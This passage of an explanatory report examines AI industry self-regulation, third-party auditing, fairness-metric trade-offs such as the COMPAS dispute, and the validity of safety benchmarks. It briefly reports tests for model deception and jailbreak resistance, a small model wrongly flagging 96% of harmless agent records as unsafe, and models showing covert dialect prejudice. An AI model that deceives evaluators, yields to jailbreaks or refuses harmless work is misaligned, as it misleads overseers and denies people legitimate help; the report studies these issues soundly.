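Bietti also criticises the critics for "ethics bashing", the habit of treating ethics as nothing more than ethics boards, codes and company publicity. These critics see moral philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, a rival to political organising, or idle theorising about problems that others must solve in practice. Bietti replies that philosophy is a way of inquiring that can be used to question a self-regulatory scheme as easily as to defend one. The political objection itself depends on philosophy, because "companies should not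 decide alone how much harm the public must accept" is a moral claim. A critic who has dismissed ethics as a façade will find that claim hard to defend.

Boycotting corporate ethics altogether has a practical drawback, because employees and advisers may learn about a product years before the public does, when it is still easy to change. Axon's ethics board kept face recognition off the company's body cameras for several years when few laws would have done so. When board members resigned, the public learned of a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed private. But a company can advertise its board for as long as the members stay.

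Finally, voluntary schemes can supply the text of later laws. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on them. A trial by willing companies can show legislators that a rule is workable. Something similar has begun in AI. Anthropic voluntarily published a safety framework in 2023, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also overlaps with companies' earlier promises. The blogger thezvi, in *The Week in AI Governance*, notes that the code strengthens those promises and adds a means of enforcement. Nearly all the important developers accepted its chapter on safety, though Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

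A company that supplies the first draft of a law can leave out whatever would hurt it most. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a way to limit this. At a summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common body to set standards. The article recommends that governments accept, provided that civil society and governments help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. The standards should cover how companies behave as well as how their technology works.

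## The case for self-regulation backed by law and outside audit

Law-backed self-regulation is a position between self-governance and full state control. It is based on Brookings' condition that somebody must be able to enforce an industry's standards. Its supporters accept that companies know their systems well and can revise rules quickly, but they agree with critics that companies have reasons to write weak rules or ignore strong ones. Researchers can examine its record because chemical makers, nuclear power companies and video-game publishers have all regulated themselves, under very different amounts of outside pressure.

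### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the standard theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They thought a regulator that punishes every breach makes willing companies resentful, while unwilling companies exploit a regulator that only persuades. Because a regulator often can't tell in advance which kind of company it is dealing with, they advised it to start gently and choose its next step based on how the company responds.

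They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. The wide base is persuasion, which should settle most cases. If a company doesn't fix the problem, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The regulator should rarely need the upper steps, but a company that expects to be fined for ignoring advice has a reason to listen to it.

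The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company can't credibly threaten to use it over a late report. The US government had this difficulty with AI in June 2026, when it went almost directly from persuasion to a ban. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

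Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules for its own operations and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's own inspectors check compliance, but the state can punish a breach of the approved rules. An AI company's safety framework could work this way. The company would still propose its own capability thresholds, but an agency could reject a threshold that was too high and fine the company for ignoring one it had approved.

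### Why poor performers join

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, an example King and Lenox give in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Every chemical company gains if the industry becomes safer, but each pays for its own precautions.

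Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million a year on preventing accidents, and each company's effort is worth $3 million to every company in the industry, including itself. If all ten spend the money, each receives $30 million in benefits and is $20 million better off. But a company that secretly stops spending saves $10 million and loses only $3 million in benefits, so it gains $7 million by free riding. If all ten companies do this, the benefits disappear.

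A fine of more than $7 million would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught one in four, the fine would have to exceed $28 million. Inspection and punishment can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a scheme with no inspection or no punishment does not reduce the temptation.

A voluntary scheme may also attract companies with bad records, which have a lot to gain from a badge that makes them look like their more careful competitors. Economists call this adverse selection. Once these companies have the badge, they may do less than they promised because outsiders can't see what they do, a problem known as moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard as general obstacles to industry self-regulation.

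### Responsible Care

King and Lenox tested this theory on Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

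US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which allowed King and Lenox to compare members with non-members. They examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

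Companies that polluted more than comparable ones were more likely to belong to the programme, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme worsened members' performance, though they found no evidence in any of their analyses that it helped.

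Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% across the industry over the period, so a member that reported only its own progress could have made the programme look successful. Only a comparison with non-members showed otherwise. The same problem arises when an AI company cites falling rates of harmful output as evidence that its promises work.

King and Lenox also suggest a more favourable interpretation. Non-members improved faster after 1990, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry later changed the scheme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme as saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that outsiders now verified a mandatory security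 programme.

Reviews of other voluntary environmental programmes have found similarly modest gains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported in 2003 that few such programmes had improved the environment much beyond what would have happened anyway. In their 2007 book *Reality Check*, the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and put the typical gain at roughly 5%.

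### When self-policing was more than symbolic

Self-regulation worked better where a regulator was watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for and reported their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which facilities kept public commitments to police themselves in this way.

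Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises the finding as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". This refines the pyramid by suggesting that a regulator gets more from frequent inspection than from frequent threats.

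Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to follow through on promises to self-police. Their companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that self-policing facilities on average had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and received less scrutiny from regulators. It found clear evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either at those with bad ones. A promise to self-police was therefore a reliable sign of later compliance only at some facilities.

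Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but couldn't replace enforcement that deters. Every facility in their sample already had to obey the Clean Air Act, so the study doesn't show how well self-policing works without a law behind it.

### Nuclear power and video games

The nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, inspect each plant and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers is putting everyone at risk. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

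The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could have ended the industry. King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents but listed several advantages it had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

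Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so the public has to trust both bodies.

Video-game ratings are harder to fit into the theory. After senators threatened legislation at hearings on violent games in 1993, the industry created a ratings board. Publishers put its ratings on their boxes, and large shops promised not to sell games rated M, for "mature", to anyone under 17, although no federal law required them to refuse.

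The Federal Trade Commission tested this promise by sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops without an adult. In 2000, 85% of them bought an M-rated game. The figure fell to 69% in 2003, 42% in 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in 2012. In the 2012 survey, 47% of the children who tried to buy music CDs with a parental warning succeeded, so shops had not simply become stricter with children in general.

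The commission could publish the results but couldn't fine a shop for selling the game. Several states passed laws to restrict sales, but courts struck them down. The Supreme Court rejected California's law in 2011, partly because the voluntary system was working well. This case shows that an industry can keep a promise without a legal penalty when an outsider keeps measuring its conduct and publishing the results. But this promise was easy to keep, because a cashier only had to check a customer's age and a refusal lost the shop one sale. The surveys also measured sales to children, not whether the games harmed them.

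### How far AI meets the conditions

Outsiders can measure some AI harms. A researcher can open a chatbot account as a 14-year-old, hold the same test conversations every few months and publish the results, much as the commission did with games. But these tests can't show what a company does with a model that only its staff can use, or whether it protects the model's weights from theft. King and Lenox relied on legally required emissions reports, and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no comprehensive public equivalent of those reports.

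Only six companies signed the September 2026 accord, so they can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical companies could. They also share a reputation. Nash, who studied US trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes arise in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. The AI industry now has that reputation, but a company can also respond with better publicity. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry's association could protect its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

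Competition is the condition least favourable to self-regulation in AI. A nuclear plant that closed for repairs was less likely to lose customers to rivals, and a shop that refused to sell a game to a teenager lost very little. The race between AI companies that Felstead describes raises the gain from cheating above the $7 million in the worked example, so AI would need stricter inspection or larger penalties than nuclear power and games did. The accord provides no penalties. Foreign competitors and developers of openly available models can also stay outside an American scheme.

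The Clean Air Act studies also suggest that self-policing mostly works at companies that already behave well. If so, a voluntary AI scheme will probably have the least effect on the companies that most need to change.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that US brokerage firms fund. It writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

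In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the AI industry to provide most of the body's funding so that it can hire leading experts and run large tests. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would initially design the tests with the companies, but later write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

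Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, and that the body should ideally start work before the end of the year. His plan starts at the base of the pyramid and eventually adds exclusion from the market, a sanction near the top. It specifies no smaller penalties, such as a fine for hiding a test result.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all proposed bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to systems they considered too dangerous.

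Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that the administration was considering an independent regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in the proposal. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

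OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. By late September, the three companies planned to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan writes that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

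The revised plan keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the government supervisor, which evidence from other industries suggests was the most important part. In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises for AI, Steele (2026) argues that even in finance, self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. Amodei has similarly called for evaluators with "employee-like access". Elon Musk suggested that companies test one another's models instead. Rivals have the necessary skills, but they have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults, or to overlook them in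 return for the same favour.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior." She wants agreed ways to measure safety, a duty to fix faults, and a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails.

### What an auditor must be able to see

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company or its product against a stated standard. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon 1,000 times and it always refuses. The test covered only that version of the chatbot, with its filters switched on. The company's staff may be using a version without filters, or the company may update the chatbot the following week.

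Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They should see models with the safeguards removed, internal test results, incident reports and records of who approved a release and why, and they should be able to interview staff. The paper describes four levels of audit:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
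|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training records, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
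| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records and computer hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. An auditor at the first level mostly accepts what the company says, so such an audit would do little to prevent free riding. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release rules, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting. The September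 accord requires an outside auditor by the end of December but doesn't specify a level.

Auditors have usually had much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically get a few weeks or even days, and often can only send questions to a model and read its answers. They rarely or never see training data or a model's inner workings. One exception is METR, a non-profit evaluator, which reviewed an unredacted Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

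Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a leak could help a rival or a weapons maker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, as outsiders already do when they examine a company before a merger.

An audit also goes out of date when the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse after a major change. They also want yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change more slowly, such as management, and automatic monitoring of the product in between.

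### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too critical. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat compared this arrangement with an alternative. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 industrial plants that had to undergo pollution audits. Plants in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors received a bonus.

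Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors under the usual system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under a new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

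This is strong evidence because chance decided which plants got the new system. But the researchers introduced the random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the rechecks and the bonus together, so we can't tell from the trial which mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the limit, so honest reports had consequences that an AI audit in the United States may not have. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is safe.

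AI auditors depend on the companies they audit for access as well as money. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who criticises one model may not get to see the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, customers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

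In other fields, regulators worry about an auditor's independence when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. There are also few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time for the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

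Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Singapore planned to start accrediting private AI testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes a commission, including the state's attorney general, that would set standards for AI auditors. Under the plan for a Standards Authority, by contrast, a body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would certify the auditors who examine those companies.

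## Can a program measure fairness or harm?

Even an independent auditor can't produce a good audit from poor measurements. Supporters of software tools think programs can measure fairness and harm well enough to act on the results, while critics think the measurements leave out much of what matters. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement with mathematics, and more of it by checking tests against one another.

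### Why fairness metrics conflict

In both groups, the welfare agency's program caught 80% of the fraud and 80% of its flags were right, yet it flagged 20% of honest people in group A and only 5% in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains such gaps with an equation that holds for any program that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

**false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR**

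Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real cases caught.

The equation follows from counting people. The first factor is the number of fraudsters divided by the number of honest people. The next is wrong flags divided by right flags, and TPR is right flags divided by fraudsters. When we multiply the three, the fraudsters and the right flags cancel out, which leaves wrong flags divided by honest people, the false positive rate.

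| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters per honest person, p / (1 − p) | 500/500 = 1 | 200/800 = 0.25 |
| Wrong flags per right flag, (1 − PPV) / PPV | 100/400 = 0.25 | 40/160 = 0.25 |
| Share of fraud caught, TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (product of the three) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Only the first row differs between the groups. Group A has four times as many fraudsters per honest person, so its honest members are four times as likely to be flagged.

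The agency can equalise the false positive rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure. If it lowers group A's rate to 5% and keeps 80% of flags correct in both groups, then by the equation it could catch only 20% of the fraud in group A, compared with 80% in group B. Or suppose it catches 80% of the fraud and flags 20% of honest people in both groups. It would then flag 160 fraudsters and 160 honest people in group B, so only half of its flags there would be correct. Chouldechova thinks that letting the share of correct flags differ between groups may be the best choice in some cases.

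### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program US courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for a new arrest within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a score below 5 to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

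COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, later renamed equivant, replied that it "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias (equivant's *Response to ProPublica*). It argued that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. ProPublica's own figures support this, with rearrest rates of 63% for flagged Black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but used different definitions of fairness.

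Chouldechova showed that these definitions could not both hold in Broward County, because the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. ProPublica's counts can be put into the equation to see how much of the gap the base rates explain:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested per person not rearrested | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per right flag | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
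| Share of rearrested people flagged | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

Some gap in false positive rates was mathematically unavoidable, but not one this large. If the flags had been equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and COMPAS had flagged equal shares of those who were rearrested, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

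Criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.72.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many rearrested people in its two-year sample. This inflated the base rates but hardly affected the error rates at the centre of ProPublica's story.

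### When the conflict disappears

Many programs give each person a probability instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% really have the property.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
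- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

The fraud example shows why the three conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudsters. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of fraudsters in it. In group A this means 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y. In group B it means 800x + 200y = 200, so x = (1 − y)/4. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 1 − y must equal a quarter of itself. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the program must give every fraudster a score of 100% and every honest person a score of 0%.

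All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

For yes-or-no flags, Chouldechova's equation has one more exception. If no flag is wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the program misses some fraud. An agency could get close to this by flagging only the most certain cases, but it would then miss more fraud.

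Recent work has made the result more general. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) relates calibration, balance, accuracy and the difference in base rates in a single equation, from which the impossibility follows. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite list of them. It also proves that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction.

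A possible way around this problem is that base rates may change in response to the program. Someone deciding whether to cheat may consider the chance of being caught. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when behaviour responds to the rule, flags can be equally reliable and error rates equal at the same time. But it proves only that such rules exist, and an agency would still have to find one and persuade the public to accept it.

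### Choosing between the metrics

The theorems still allow people to choose a metric, but whoever chooses one gives up another. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend any. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness.

One sensible way to choose a measure of fairness is to ask which mistake hurts people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high score a longer sentence. If the difference were 12 months, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would serve 5.4 extra months on average, and similar white defendants 2.8. The false positive rate measures this injustice directly. If a high score instead brought help with finding work and housing, the mistake that hurt people would be giving a low score to someone who needed help, and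 COMPAS made this mistake with a larger share of white defendants in that position. The same scores would therefore put Black defendants at a disadvantage under one policy and white defendants under the other.

Requiring equal error rates can also reduce public safety. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, found in the Broward County data that the trade-off between public safety and common definitions of fairness can be large. Defendants, victims and taxpayers may reasonably disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, so the choice belongs to a body with legitimate authority to make it, such as a legislature or a court.

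### Proxies and construct validity

These calculations also rely on records of arrests rather than crimes, the weakness that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai pointed out. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of COMPAS's "false positives" probably reoffended without being caught, and if this happened more often in one group, the error rates may be misleading.

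An arrest is a proxy, something we can record that stands in for something we can't. Social scientists use the term "construct" for the thing they want to know about, such as intelligence, health or fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this thinking to algorithms, arguing that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct.

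Researchers can ask several questions about a proxy, such as the hospital program's use of cost to stand for need:

- **Does it cover the whole construct?** Cost leaves out illness that nobody has treated.
- **Does it agree with other measures of the same thing?** Cost disagreed with the number of chronic conditions.
- **Is it independent of things it shouldn't measure?** Cost partly reflects whether a patient can get to a doctor.

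Fairness is especially hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. For their review of software engineering, Valença and de Souza Santos also examined 25 texts from law, sociology and other human sciences. They had planned to ask which metrics each set of texts used, but found that the question didn't apply to the human-science texts, which treat fairness as a matter of history, inequality and power. Their authors would probably say that even a very accurate fairness metric measures something other than fairness.

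### Do language-model tests measure what they claim to?

Developers mostly assess language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

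The review also depended on judgement, and where two experts assessed the same article, their agreement was only moderate. Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning or programming. Only 8.1% concerned alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend.

Safety may be harder to test than ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, only because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. Safety also depends on who uses a model and in what setting, which a fixed list of questions can't fully represent.

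### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark may measure general ability instead of safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model that is better at everything, and its score on a truthfulness test rises as a result. The company could then advertise this general improvement as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues call this "safetywashing" in their 2024 paper of the same name.

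To find out which benchmarks allow this, they gave each model a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. These are some of their results for chat models:

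| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with an answer | Is not biased | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
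| BBQ, questions without an answer | Is not biased | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%.

The two results for BBQ, a popular bias test, show how much the details of a test matter. A typical BBQ question might describe an old man and a young man at a ticket machine and ask which of them couldn't use it. In one version, the text doesn't give the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. In the other version, the text gives the answer. A model can do well on that version by reading carefully, and BBQ includes it only for comparison.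 Yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used this second version as a safety measure.

A test with a high correlation can still be useful. Someone who wants truthful answers may not care whether they come from safety research or from a larger model. The source matters more to someone judging whether a company has kept a promise to work on safety, because the score could have risen without that work. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

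### Tests with the same name can disagree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They reasoned that two tests of bias should rank the models in a similar order, and that a test of bias should agree less with a test of reasoning. But safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

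They also found that a model's accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with its results on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so customers may learn more about the model's reasoning ability than about its bias.

Two tests may also agree only weakly when both are accurate. Desai and colleagues note that bias may have several parts, and each test could correctly measure a different one. In that case, a company should report several results and explain what each covers, because a single "bias score" would hide the differences.

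The same difficulty affects tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions, wrongly calling 96% of the harmless records unsafe. A developer could choose or reject the same model depending on which benchmark they read.

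The benchmark that uses these records, R-Judge, also has a weak scoring rule. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, and a program that called every record unsafe without reading any would score 0.690 out of 1. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. This fault is easy to fix once noticed. A measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records would score the program that calls everything unsafe at 0.5, the same as guessing.

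### Bias that direct questions miss

Modern chatbots rarely say yes when asked whether one race is less intelligent than another, so researchers have looked for bias in less direct ways.

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. They asked the models to guess what each writer was like or to make decisions about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the same models gave much more positive answers. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions but had not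 removed the prejudice about dialect.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2025. They adapted a psychological test that measures bias by how people pair words, such as linking one group with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests such as BBQ, but Bai and colleagues found indirect bias in every category they examined. This bias was strongest for race and tended to be greater in larger models.

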